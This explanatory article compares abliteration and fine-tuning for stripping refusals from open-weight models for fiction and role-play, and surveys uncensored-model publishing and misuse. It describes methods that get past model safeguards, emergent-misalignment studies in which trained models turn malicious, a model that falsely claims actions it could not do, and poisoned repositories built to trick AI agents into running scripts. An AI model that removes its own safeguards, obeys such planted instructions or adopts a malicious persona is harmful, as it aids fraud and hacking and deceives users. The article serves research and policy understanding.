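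The court study also offers a rough check on writing quality. Three judge models rated the accuracy and tone of the translations from 1 to 5, and the edited model scored 0.01 to 0.09 points lower than the original. An employee who tried the edited model informally found it wordier, which fits the longer confessions in Fafuła's experiment. These ratings are weak evidence of how well the model handles plot, originality or a character's voice, because a model can translate well and still tell stories poorly.

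### Can a character still say no?

A role-play partner that agrees to everything soon becomes dull. The innkeeper with the hidden grain has to keep refusing the soldier, perhaps for twenty turns, and abliteration might make her give in too easily. If the refusal direction promotes refusal words, as Zhao's group thought, removing it could make "no" less likely. The extra "yes" answers from Ko's edited Bolt are consistent with this.

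There are also reasons to expect the innkeeper to keep refusing the soldier. When she refuses him, the model is doing what the user asked, which is different from the model refusing the user. In tests by Joad's group, many refusals unrelated to safety survived the edit. The edited Llama 3.3 also scored half a point higher than the original on a test of following instructions.

Without a system prompt, Ko's other model, an edited Qwen, affirmed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic. A four-sentence system prompt raised its score to between 0.93 and 0.97, close to the maximum for the opposite position. A character card works in a similar way to such a prompt.

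In Ko's test, though, the model answered one question at a time and nobody argued with its answers. The soldier can plead, offer money and threaten, and each attempt adds more text between the card and the current turn. A proper test would give the same card to the original and edited versions of a model, have the soldier apply the same pressure to both, and count the turns until the innkeeper reveals the grain.

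### What role-players report

Direct evidence about fiction comes from role-players' anecdotes. One role-player, McUH, had tried several other abliterated models and found them all bad, "losing intelligence, creativity, personality", but called Labonne's edited Llama 3.1 70B the best local model for role-play at the time, ahead of the fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 they had tried. McUH said it moved the plot along without prompting, usually kept track of three characters besides the user's, and with some help could sustain a consistent story for hundreds of messages.

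The model could also play evil characters, but McUH noticed "some positive bias". When events went very badly for the user's character, the model tended to add some kind of help, so it was a poor choice for stories without hope. It also held back in extreme scenes, although persistent steering could overcome this. McUH recommended it to people who did not need extreme violence or erotic role-play. This limitation is odd for an uncensored model, because such scenes are a large part of why people remove refusals.

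Labonne had copied this edit from Llama 3, so it may have been incomplete. That could explain both the strengths and the hesitation, since an incomplete edit could do less damage and leave more caution behind. The model's size may have helped too. McUH did not describe playing the same stories with the original Llama 3.1, so the positive bias may not come from the edit. Labonne later linked to the review from the model's page, and model makers have little reason to link to bad reviews.

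Some of what players blame on abliteration may have other causes. Home users often run compressed copies of a model to save memory, and McUH noticed a drop in quality in the smallest ones. An outdated template, the file that arranges messages before the model reads them, can also cause problems. Fafuła had to discard his first run of the edited Gemma because the outdated template included in the download wrapped the system prompt in stray brackets and turned its line breaks into visible codes. In role-play, the same fault would garble the character card.

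## Fine-tuning for the same goal, and how it differs

McUH preferred an abliterated Llama 3.1 to the fine-tuned versions they had tried, which is surprising if abliteration only removes something. Abliteration doesn't teach a model new plots, phrases or villains. Fine-tuning trains the model on text that somebody chose, so it can change how the model writes as well as which requests it refuses. How much the model learns depends on the text. Hobbyists use ordinary instructions with the refusals filtered out, pairs of replies in which the compliant one is marked as better, and fiction or role-play transcripts.

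### Instructions with the refusals filtered out

Hartford started from the base model instead of removing refusals from a finished one. He repeated WizardLM's original training as closely as he could, but left out the replies that refused and those he considered biased. Training the smallest version, with 7 billion parameters, took about 26 hours on four data-centre graphics cards.

The replies he kept still came from ChatGPT, so a model made this way will probably write fiction as ChatGPT did in 2023, but with fewer refusals.

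A reader asked Hartford how he could find biased answers automatically, and whether he was just replacing them with his own bias. The objection is fair, since refusals tend to use stock phrases that a program can search for, but a slanted answer can look like any other. Hartford wanted a neutral starting point to which each community could add its own values.

His later Dolphin models follow the same approach, but they do not always comply. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *Model is not uncensored*, a user complained that a Dolphin model built on Mistral 7B had answered a question about making an illegal drug with a warning and a suggestion to seek help. Hartford replied that "uncensored" meant only that the instruction data contained no refusals, and that the base model had leanings he could not undo. He said that training it to comply would take many examples of unethical answers, "a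 step I am unwilling to take", and suggested using the system prompt instead.

The user pointed out that the raw Mistral model completed anything. Both of them may have been right. A base model given the start of a recipe continues the recipe. Once training has taught it to reply as an assistant, its most likely reply may be what assistants say in the web pages it learned from, which is often a refusal. The model card for *WizardLM 1.0 Uncensored Llama2 13b* also concedes that there is no such thing as a "truly uncensored" model.

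### Pairs that reward compliance

Preference training can do what Hartford declined to do, if the compliant reply in each pair is marked as better than the refusal. DPO compares the model in training with the original. If π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to a reply y, and π₀(y) the probability that the original gave it, DPO tries to increase

m = log(π(c) / π₀(c)) − log(π(r) / π₀(r)),

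where c is the compliant reply and r the refusal. If training doubles the probability of c and halves that of r, then m = log 2 + log 2, or about 1.39.

But m also rises if both replies become less likely, provided the refusal's probability falls by a larger factor. If c drops to half its old probability and r to a quarter, m is log 2, about 0.69. DPO can therefore succeed by making refusals rare without making the preferred reply, or its style, any more likely. The model learns whatever distinguishes the two replies, so if the main difference is that one refuses, the result may be close to that of abliteration. The model can also learn something about writing if the preferred reply is better written.

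*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, groups the training methods by their data. Some developers remove refusals from ordinary data, as Hartford did, while others add harmful material to make the model better at producing it. Compliance pairs can belong to either group, depending on what the compliant replies contain.

The maker of one role-play model trained it partly on compliance pairs, with uneven results. In the discussion *Thanks, but it's still highly censored for certain things*, a user who sent it single requests with no character card found that it would list swear words but hesitated to joke about a politician and sometimes refused to write an erotic poem. Two other users, who gave the model a card, reported no refusals even in explicit role-play. The maker had built it for role-play and had no interest in "chasing zero shot ghosts", meaning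 requests sent without any context.

Neither of the satisfied users described trying the original Llama 3 with the same card, so their reports do not show how much the training contributed.

### Fiction and role-play transcripts

Much of what readers dislike in a chat model's fiction comes from its training as an assistant, not only from its refusals. In *Narrative Flattening* (2026), Li, Zhu and colleagues gave the same story openings to an OLMo base model and the three versions produced by later stages of its training, then compared the continuations with those by human authors. The later training made shifts of theme more uniform, replaced strong emotions with neutral ones and made the stories more alike in style. The gap between the models' and humans' writing was widest for stories from *The New Yorker* and smaller for amateur fiction. Since all four versions share an architecture and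 initial training, the later training must be responsible. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of refusal training, but it gives little reason to expect that removing refusals alone would restore the lost variety.

Training on novels addresses the problem directly. Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, argue that fiction needs deception, moral ambiguity and unreliable narrators, all of which assistant training discourages. Their company, Pageshift Entertainment, used language models to summarise about 6,000 public-domain novels, first by scene, then by chapter, then as a whole. The summaries recorded what happened in each scene and how it was written, including its pace and how much of it was dialogue.

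The training then ran in the opposite direction. Given a short request, the model learned to write an outline of the book, then more detailed plans, and finally the novel's original text. Other models had written the plans, but people had written the prose it learned to imitate. The trained model beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on writing quality. The company doesn't present this as a way to remove refusals. A model that learns from public-domain novels will also learn a lot of old-fashioned prose.

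*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) compared professionally trained writers with models imitating acclaimed authors. Expert readers strongly preferred the human writing when the models were only prompted, but preferred the models' writing after fine-tuning on the authors' books. A related analysis in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) used versions of GPT-4o, a hosted model that nobody outside OpenAI can abliterate. With prompting alone, experts' ratings of quality correlated at 0.64 with how faithfully a passage matched the author's style. After fine-tuning, the correlation fell to 0.39. The researchers think experts had been marking passages down for clichés, purple prose and over-explanation, and that fine-tuning removed many of these faults.

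Role-play training does something similar for a single character. For *Beware of Your Po!* (2025), Zhao, Hu and colleagues trained 95 copies of Llama 3 8B, each to play a different character. They scored the replies by how much their wording overlapped with reference answers. Training raised the average score from 19.6 to 27.3, while describing the character in the system prompt, as a character card does, raised it only to 21.5.

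The measure favours training, because a model trained on similar answers will reuse their phrases. It also doesn't assess whether a scene is any good. Still, the gap between 21.5 and 27.3 is some evidence that examples can teach a model a voice that it doesn't pick up from a description, which is all an abliterated model has.

A model can learn to sound like a character without adopting the character's beliefs. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) examined models' internal representations after character training and found little change in what they represented as true. A model trained to play a medieval innkeeper could presumably insist that the sun goes round the earth and still represent the claim as false.

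### Losing refusals by accident

The same role-play training also unintentionally weakened refusals. Before training, Llama 3 8B refused 98.5% of a set of harmful requests. The 95 role-play models refused 74.8% on average. Refusals fell most in the models trained as villains. The Freddy Krueger model refused only 23.5%, and the model of Gaston, from *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7%. The Stephen Hawking model still refused 88.9%.

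*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data could weaken a model's safety training, even without malicious intent. The finding alarmed people because companies routinely fine-tune chat models for their own purposes.

Later work has shown that the effect of fine-tuning on refusals depends heavily on the kind of data. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), Cao, Lyu and colleagues made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, using only harmless data. The original Llama 3.1 8B complied with 0.7% of harmful requests. After LoRA training on 1,600 general instructions, it complied with 34% to 59%, depending on the dataset and the run. After the same amount of training on school mathematics or medical exam questions, it complied with 0.3% to 1.4%.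 Training all the weights instead of a LoRA had a larger effect, raising compliance to as much as 84% after general instructions.

The pattern was not perfect. Mathematics training weakened refusals in one OLMo model, and some models lost only a few points from general instructions.

Cao's group also tested whether the fine-tuned models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. They trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart from the original model's activations, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last word of the request, it worked almost perfectly in all 138, including one that complied with over 90% of harmful requests. At the end of the chat template, just before the reply begins, the activations for harmful requests had moved towards those for harmless ones. Models whose refusals had weakened kept a median of 38% of the original separation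 there, compared with 87% in the others. Abliterated models also seem to keep some representation of harm after they stop refusing, so the two methods may have similar effects in this respect.

*Safety Offset Learning* (2026), by Wang, Hu and colleagues, offers an explanation for the lost refusals. If a model tends to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, training it on normal answers to them teaches it to answer instead, and this habit can carry over to requests that really are harmful. In the experiments, this happened only when the original model refused many of the training requests and those requests shared no superficial pattern that would let it learn a narrower rule. Ordinary instruction data had a comparatively modest effect, smaller than Cao reported for the same Llama model, though the two groups trained and measured differently.

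Fiction can supply such examples. The original model might have declined to write a scene in which the soldier threatens the innkeeper. Training on the finished scene teaches it to write such scenes instead of refusing, and also teaches it how a threat should sound. This would help explain the results for villains, though Zhao's group did not test the explanation.

Teaching a model to speak in character can be at least partly separated from the loss of refusals. Zhao's group developed a form of training that keeps the model close to its original behaviour on the examples most likely to weaken its refusals. In a test on ten characters, Llama refused 76.4% of harmful requests after ordinary training and 92.5% after the modified training. Its role-play scores were almost the same, at 26.6 and 26.9.

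### Does training on villains make a model malicious?

A model that has lost its refusals does harmful things when asked. This differs from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code or giving bad medical advice, makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. Such a model may give a malicious answer to an innocent question.

The result is not always consistent. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) describes training a Qwen model on six kinds of bad behaviour. Some of the resulting models gave harmful answers and described themselves as misaligned, while others gave harmful answers but described themselves as well-behaved AI systems.

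Some findings make it plausible that training a model on murderers' dialogue could have the same effect. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) identified activation patterns that cause the misbehaviour, then searched a million web documents for text that triggers them. They found many stories about villains and domination.

Training models on those documents, however, did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, while training them on instruction-and-reply pairs that a model had written from the same content did. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) likewise found that human-written data caused broad misalignment only if the trained model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Whether the text teaches the assistant to answer as a villain seems to matter more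 than whether the text contains one.

According to *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning on replies that displayed an "evil" character trait produced stronger and more consistent misalignment than fine-tuning on replies with incorrect advice. It also did less damage to the model's general ability, so ordinary tests might not reveal the misalignment.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that such a model has acquired an evil persona. They could predict the bad behaviour from the original model's activations, because answers tended to be more evil when the test question lay closer to the average training example. The correlation between this distance and how evil the answers were averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. The format of the training data also made a large difference.

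Role-play transcripts fall between a novel and an evil assistant's chat logs. The villain's lines take the place of the assistant's replies, but a character card usually explains that they belong to a role. If Li's group is right about distance, the worst effects should appear in scenes like those in the training data, where the user wants villainy anyway, and fade as the user moves on to ordinary questions. These experiments don't guarantee that. The damage may be easy to undo, since in *Persona Features* 200 harmless examples fully reversed the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

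### Both methods on the same model

Three studies have applied fine-tuning and abliteration to the same models. All of them fine-tuned for compliance with harmful requests, not for better fiction.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, compared abliterated and fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 models of several sizes. They asked the models 100 harmless trivia questions and had Claude 3.5 Haiku rate the answers. Fine-tuning typically lowered answer quality by 10 to 30 percentage points, though less so in larger models. Quality fell even when the training data were harmless. Abliteration left quality about the same. Scores on a multiple-choice test hardly changed under either method.

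In *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, Halloran (2026) compared six models, three of which write out their reasoning before they answer. His fine-tuning data was mostly book passages, with a small share of harmful examples. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests each model refused and its score on an instruction-following test.

| Model | Refusals: original | Fine-tuned | Abliterated | Instructions: original | Fine-tuned | Abliterated |
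|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.4 | 24.9 | 9.9 | 79.9 | 30.9 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 99.4 | 24.6 | 38.7 | 86.8 | 54.7 | 86.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 80.5 | 50.8 | 22.4 | 54.6 | 27.6 | 53.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning | 45.4 | 21.7 | 26.2 | 64.3 | 35.9 | 64.7 |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning | 81.2 | 34.8 | 70.6 | 38.0 | 37.4 | 38.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, reasoning | 39.3 | 28.8 | 26.5 | 73.5 | 31.9 | 76.5 |

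Fine-tuning removed more refusals in three of the six models and abliteration removed more in the other three, so neither is generally stronger. Fine-tuning had much worse side effects, lowering performance by an average of 13.4% across seven tests of ability, compared with 2.2% for abliteration. In five of the six models, it also badly damaged the ability to follow instructions, which a model needs to keep to a character card.

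The training text was mostly book passages, so this is a warning for people who train on fiction that a model trained to continue prose may get worse at following instructions. But Halloran's training was designed to remove refusals, and a developer who wanted a good role-play partner would include examples of instructions and character cards.

*Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) added reinforcement learning to the comparison. The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B to imitate harmful replies. They trained a second with reinforcement learning, using a judge model that gave higher scores to more harmful replies, and abliterated a third. All three became highly compliant. On mathematical word problems, the original model scored 76.9%, the abliterated copy 77.0%, the reinforcement learning copy 77.5% and the imitation copy 2.4%.

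The collapse reflects this particular training more than fine-tuning in general. Kabir and Tiganj note that they could have stopped the imitation training sooner, with less damage but also less compliance, and that the two kinds of training used different settings. They also ran each method only once. Reinforcement learning succeeded on the same test, so training a model to comply need not ruin its mathematics.

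Reinforcement learning also made the models so compliant that they claimed to have done things they could not do and described nonexistent things as if they were real. When asked about invented subjects, the Llama model trained this way treated them as real 97% of the time, compared with 16% for the original and 12.5% for the abliterated version. An author may be happy for a model to invent freely, but not when asking it a factual question about the period in which a story is set.

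The researchers then restored the original refusal direction to each model. Refusals largely came back in the abliterated models, partly in those trained by reinforcement learning, and not at all in those trained by imitation. This is good evidence that abliteration is the narrower change. Imitation had altered the models in many places, so restoring one direction made no difference.

### The methods side by side

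The table summarises how the methods usually compare. The entries for fine-tuning are rougher, because the result depends so heavily on the data.

| | Abliteration | Filtered instructions | Compliance pairs | Fiction and role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples needed | Harmful and harmless requests, without replies | Requests with full replies | Requests with a better and a worse reply | Books, scenes or conversations |
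| Computing cost | Low, but higher with an automated search | High from a base model, much lower with LoRA | Moderate | Low for one character, high for whole novels |
| What changes | Removes refusals and adds no material | Teaches the model to answer without teaching it to refuse | Makes refusal less likely relative to compliance | Teaches prose, pacing or a character's voice |
| Effect on style | Unintended and usually small | Copies the replies, often an assistant's | Depends on how the paired replies differ | Can be large |
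| Refusals left | Almost none to nearly all, depending on model and edit | Some, from the base model | Some, mostly outside role-play | Varies widely with the character |
| Damage to ability | Usually small, occasionally severe | Little direct evidence | Little direct evidence | Possible loss of instruction-following |
| Predictability | The formula is exact, but its effects vary | Depends on the data and the run | Depends on the pairs and the run | Depends on the data, the character and the run |

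Abliteration produces the same edit every time if someone computes the same direction from the same requests. But automated tools search at random for the best variant, which is why refusal rates shifted so much when Young repeated his searches for *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* Fine-tuning is no more consistent. When Cao's group repeated the same training with a different random seed, compliance with harmful requests varied by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26.

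Both methods also change more than refusals. Fafuła found that abliterated models were more optimistic about share prices, and the role-play models lost refusals that nobody had tried to remove. The contrast between removing a behaviour and teaching a manner of writing describes what each method can add, but not everything it changes.

An abliterated model uses the same edited weights for every text, whether it is speaking as a character or answering a question about one. Fine-tuning teaches behaviour in particular contexts, and that behaviour may not carry over to others. In *Good model for its size but can engage guardrails*, McUH described a role-play fine-tune that never refused during the story. But when McUH stepped outside the story and asked for a character description to use in generating a picture, the model moralised about what was allowed and sometimes refused. Once it agreed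 only after remarking that all parties had given consent. The request probably triggered the model's original assistant behaviour, which the role-play training had left largely unchanged.

This may be one reason McUH preferred the abliterated Llama 3.1. Another may be that the edit preserved more of the original model's ability, while the fine-tunes lost some of it as they gained a new style. McUH did not name those fine-tunes or say what was wrong with them, and other players may value a distinctive voice more highly. The preference shows that a model that writes well and has had its refusals removed can be more useful than a weaker one trained for the purpose, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning has no benefit.

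### Models that combine the methods

Many published models combine abliteration and fine-tuning. Hobbyists abliterate finished role-play fine-tunes, which can still refuse often. They also train abliterated models further, as Labonne did with DPO to repair the damage from abliteration. In principle, combining the two methods gives a model both a new writing style and fewer refusals.

The order of the steps matters because later training can restore refusals. Halloran trained his abliterated models on a large collection of ordinary, harmless instructions, and all of them then refused more often. The three that do not write out their reasoning recovered between 40.5% and 69.8% of their refusals. This looks like the opposite of Cao's group's finding that similar data weakened refusals in unedited models. Training on ordinary replies may make both kinds of model moderately cautious, so that abliterated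 models refuse more and unedited models refuse less. The replies may also include some refusals, as Hartford found in the early instruction data. Neither experiment establishes whether these explanations are correct.

The simplest form of merging averages the weights of two models derived from the same original, without further training. Someone might merge a fine-tune that writes good prose with one that follows instructions well, hoping the result does both.

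An average can also dilute an edit. Let W′ be a matrix from an abliterated model, with no component along the refusal direction r̂, and V the matching matrix from a role-play fine-tune that nobody has abliterated. The component of their equal average is

r̂ᵀ(½W′ + ½V) = ½r̂ᵀV,

so half of the fine-tune's ability to write along that direction survives. If a column of V has a component of 6.6, the merged column has 3.3. Half the component need not mean half the refusals, since a model may refuse only when the signal passes some threshold. Abliterating the merged model afterwards avoids the dilution, but that edit may bring side effects of its own.

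With mixtures like these, it is hard to tell from players' reports which step caused a behavior. A merged model might write a convincing murderer but have the innkeeper give up her grain at the first threat. The cause could be the fine-tuning on novels, the training on preference pairs, the abliteration edit or the averaging of weights. To find out, someone would have to play the same scene with the versions from before each step, and makers do not always publish them.

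## Who publishes uncensored models, and how they are misused

Someone who abliterates a model so that it will play a convincing murderer also makes it more willing to help with fraud, malware and weapons, because the edit applies to every request. Arditi's group found that it suppressed refusals across a test set that included fraud and malware. The effect can vary with the subject, as Young found with malicious-code requests, but a novelist can't use the standard edit to remove only the refusals that interrupt a murder scene.

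Removing a model's refusals matters little while the model stays on the computer of someone who only writes fiction with it. Once that person uploads it, anyone can download it for any purpose.

### Who makes the models and who copies them

In September 2026 10a Labs published the most detailed survey of uncensored model uploads. The company searched Hugging Face for those published between January 2024 and early March 2026 and found 17,727 candidate repositories, the pages that hold a model's files. It used GPT-5 to sort them and discard about 30% as irrelevant. The rest were 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 repackaged copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets. An original is a model whose maker removed the refusals, by abliteration, fine-tuning or a related method. A repackaged copy is the same model in a compressed format that runs on ordinary computers.

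10a Labs counted at least 1,055 makers of uncensored models, of whom 61% had published a single model and only 24% also repackaged models. Repackaging is more concentrated, with three accounts producing 52% of all the copies. One takes requests from users, and another has converted more than 26,000 models of every kind, only 6% of them uncensored. The publisher huihui-ai, whose models Fafuła tested on share prices, released 192 original models, which other people repackaged into about 1,800 copies.

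Makers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before November 2025, when a free tool automated the edit. Over the next four and a half months, they published about 338 a month, and the number of makers grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

The tool accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026. If that share held for the whole period, people using other methods still published about 155 models a month, well above the old rate, so the tool may not explain the entire rise. But 38% of the originals in the survey have no record of which tool was used, and some of those may also have been made with this one.

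### What people build with them

10a Labs also searched GitHub, the main code-sharing website, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37% of them, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing software made up 16% each. Another 76 applications were for sexual role-play and 16 were for sexual stories. These 92 averaged 3.7 stars (users' bookmarks), compared with about seven for all the applications.

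The 92 applications are a poor guide to how many people use uncensored models for fiction, because a role-player can load a character card into a general chatbot and doesn't need a dedicated program.

10a Labs classed 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. Its definition covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could describe some explicit fiction. The company called the other 75% "ambiguous" and had no category for harmless applications. The share built for crime could therefore be lower than 25%, or higher if some of the ambiguous cybersecurity tools are meant for criminals.

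The number of new applications per month rose from about 30 in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 in late 2025. The growth began before the automated tool appeared and coincided with the growth of Ollama, a service that makes models easy to download and run. Ollama is mentioned in the documentation of 43% of the applications. 10a Labs concludes that developers respond more to how easily they can install a model than to how many models exist. That is plausible, though AI coding assistants were improving over the same months and would have made any small application quicker to write.

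### Why copies outlast takedowns

When Hugging Face removes a repository, copies under other accounts and on other services such as Ollama remain online. Each original has an average of 2.4 copies, so removing it often makes little difference to anyone who wants the model.

This also happened in November 2026 with models that were dangerous to their own users. Hugging Face had disabled five repositories that contained malicious files. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that on 29 November one of the files was still available on Ollama, with a digital fingerprint that matched the original. People who had already downloaded the files also still had them.

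Takedowns would be more effective if platforms targeted the few accounts that do most of the copying. One of the three largest of these accounts has disappeared from Hugging Face since 10a Labs collected its data. But such accounts may also repackage ordinary models for people with modest computers, who would lose a useful service if the accounts were removed.

GPT-5 classified each repository once, and nobody checked a sample by hand, so the survey's error rate is unknown. Some repositories may contain the same weights. The survey leaves out private repositories and Chinese platforms such as ModelScope, which suggests the true total is larger. It also counts what people published without measuring use, and a program on GitHub may have no users. However, earlier counts were of the same order of magnitude. Sokhansanj profiled 8,608 uncensored models in 2025, and *Consiglieres in the Shadow*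 identified about 11,000.

### Willingness and skill

Removing refusals makes a model comply with more requests, but it doesn't add any knowledge of computer networks or chemistry. The model may still write malware that doesn't work.

In November 2026 an intruder at Prime Intellect, a company that hosts open-weight models, replaced a DeepSeek model with a copy that had its refusals removed. Customers used the substitute for 53 hours. *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company later tested the substitute and found that refusals had fallen to zero while scores on two tests of ability had not changed, so customers who monitored only the quality of its answers would not have noticed the change.

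To a first approximation, the chance that a harmful request gets useful help is

P(help) = P(the model agrees) × P(it succeeds if it agrees).

Suppose editing a model raises the chance that it complies with a harmful request from 5% to 100%. If the model succeeds at one in a thousand of the tasks it attempts, the chance of useful help rises from 0.005% to 0.1%, and if it succeeds at 12% of them, the chance rises from 0.6% to 12%. Both are 20-fold increases, but only the second model becomes much use to a criminal.

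This is why early tests of edited models are a poor guide to the present risk. In *Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70b Agents*, Lermen, Dziemian and Pimpale (2024) removed the refusal direction from Llama 3.1 70B and ran it as an agent, a model that uses other software to carry out a task in several steps. They found that it could complete harmful tasks such as bribing officials or preparing phishing attacks, which use messages to trick people into revealing passwords.

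The unedited Llama 3.1 also attempted most of the harmful tasks. Lermen and colleagues conclude that safety training for conversation does not carry over well to work as an agent. Much of the test therefore had no refusals for abliteration to remove, so the study shows how weak Llama's safeguards were better than it shows how much harm abliteration adds. Its benchmark was also small, and far more capable open-weight models have appeared since.

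### How capable the open models have become

Since 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has compared open-weight models with closed ones on hacking tasks. In mid-2026 the best open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

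The estimate of four months comes from 70 short tasks, each testing one skill. The strongest open model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from February 2026. The longer estimate comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, one of which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives this result less weight because it used only a few such networks, and they lacked the active defenders a real company might have. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's testing centre, CAISI, similarly puts the model's hacking ability level with that of a closed model from February.

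A short gap between closed and open-weight models leaves defenders less time. While only closed models have a dangerous ability, their developers can watch for misuse and ban customers, and security teams can use the models to repair software. Once an open-weight model has the same ability, abliteration or a similar method can remove its refusals, and nobody can recall the copies.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, arrived in August 2026. The company held back the weights for two weeks so that selected security partners could evaluate them, then released them under the MIT licence (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) judged it comparable to a model that Anthropic had restricted in April because of its hacking ability. GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser weaknesses in 12%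 of attempts.

They also found that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. Anthropic sells closed models and gains from a comparison that favours them, but AISI had also found that refusals barely hindered its tests of earlier open models. It overcame a DeepSeek model's occasional refusals by trying again. If repeating a request gets past a refusal, abliteration adds more convenience and reliability than access. It would matter more for an equally capable open-weight model whose refusals were harder to get past.

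Size also separates these models from the ones most people run at home. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, which would take up 160 gigabytes even if compressed to four bits each. In the 10a Labs survey, 41% of the uncensored repositories held models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. A model used for role-play on a home computer is unlikely to be able to hack into a bank. A hosted service removes this barrier because the customer doesn't need hardware that can run the model.

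### Evidence of real misuse

Criminals want models that don't refuse. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) describes a subscription service that the security company Sophos found could generate malware. But services sold as "uncensored" don't always run on edited open-weight models. Todd reports, in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*, that researchers found in August 2026 that a chatbot marketed to criminals was Grok, xAI's closed model, resold through a jailbreak.

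People who download uncensored models can be victims themselves. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned nearly 3.3 million public repositories and found only five malicious ones that Hugging Face later disabled. Two hid a Windows program that gives an attacker control of the computer. The other three were designed to trick AI agents into downloading and running a script. At least four of the five had "abliterated" or "uncensored" in their names, so the attackers presumably expected people looking for such models to be easy targets. The title overstates the number of victims, because the five repositories had 2,428 downloads in total and a download does not always infect a computer.

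Investigators did not trace a fraud or break-in to the help of an abliterated model in any of these cases. This is only weakly reassuring, because an attacker who runs a model privately leaves no record with a provider, and the victim sees only the result.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert has argued that open models have so far done less harm than people feared. In early October 2026, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. Discoveries of critical software flaws then surged. In Lambert (2026), *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, he mostly stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He noted that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. The research group Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could copy files from the computer of anyone who opened it in Firefox, but a criminal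 would still have to get people to visit the page. Lambert expected a costly period of repair rather than a collapse. His argument is about hacking, so it leaves open how much edited models help with fraud or harassment, which take less skill.

### A company that sells abliterated models

On 31 August 2026 Abliteration, a start-up in Palo Alto, launched a hosted version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed. The company used orthogonalisation, the operation used in the original abliteration edit, and promises on its website that the model's reasoning and coding "carry over unchanged". The Prime Intellect tests make that plausible for general ability, but published studies have found smaller changes in truthfulness and judgement that ordinary ability tests can miss.

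A spokesperson for the company Abliteration told Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, that its models will not generate text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm. The company's home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, lists security testers, content moderators, researchers and defence contractors as the intended customers. The company offers them audits and lets them set their own rules, and by default it retains no data. Businesses with confidential work will value that, but it also leaves the company with less evidence if a customer commits a crime.

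Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, objected that US companies were selling access to dangerous capabilities "without any regulation". Wright called it reckless to respond to excessive refusals by abolishing safeguards, but acknowledged that customers of mainstream services had complained about refusals of harmless questions on security and biology.

Venice.ai, which sells access to many models, commissioned an uncensored one from Eric Hartford that combined fine-tuning with orthogonalisation. Venice also sells a model for uncensored role-play. 10a Labs found 73 repackaged copies of the commissioned model on Hugging Face, made by some of the same accounts that copy hobbyists' work. It also found at least one application built on Venice's products that imitates a known criminal chatbot.

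### Licences and platform rules

A developer can attach conditions to a model's weights. Meta releases Llama under its own licence, with an acceptable use policy that forbids illegal uses such as fraud, malware and the sexual exploitation of children. The MIT licence on GLM-5.3 has no such list and lets people modify and resell the model. Meta is unlikely to learn what an anonymous user does with Llama at home, so its conditions mainly restrain companies and people who publish under a traceable name.

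Hosting platforms are better placed to act because they can see what people upload. Hugging Face prohibits content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access to them, and content that attempts to generate malicious code, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. It is unclear how this applies to an abliterated model, because the edit makes the model more likely to write malware on request, but the person who made it may have wanted it to write horror stories.

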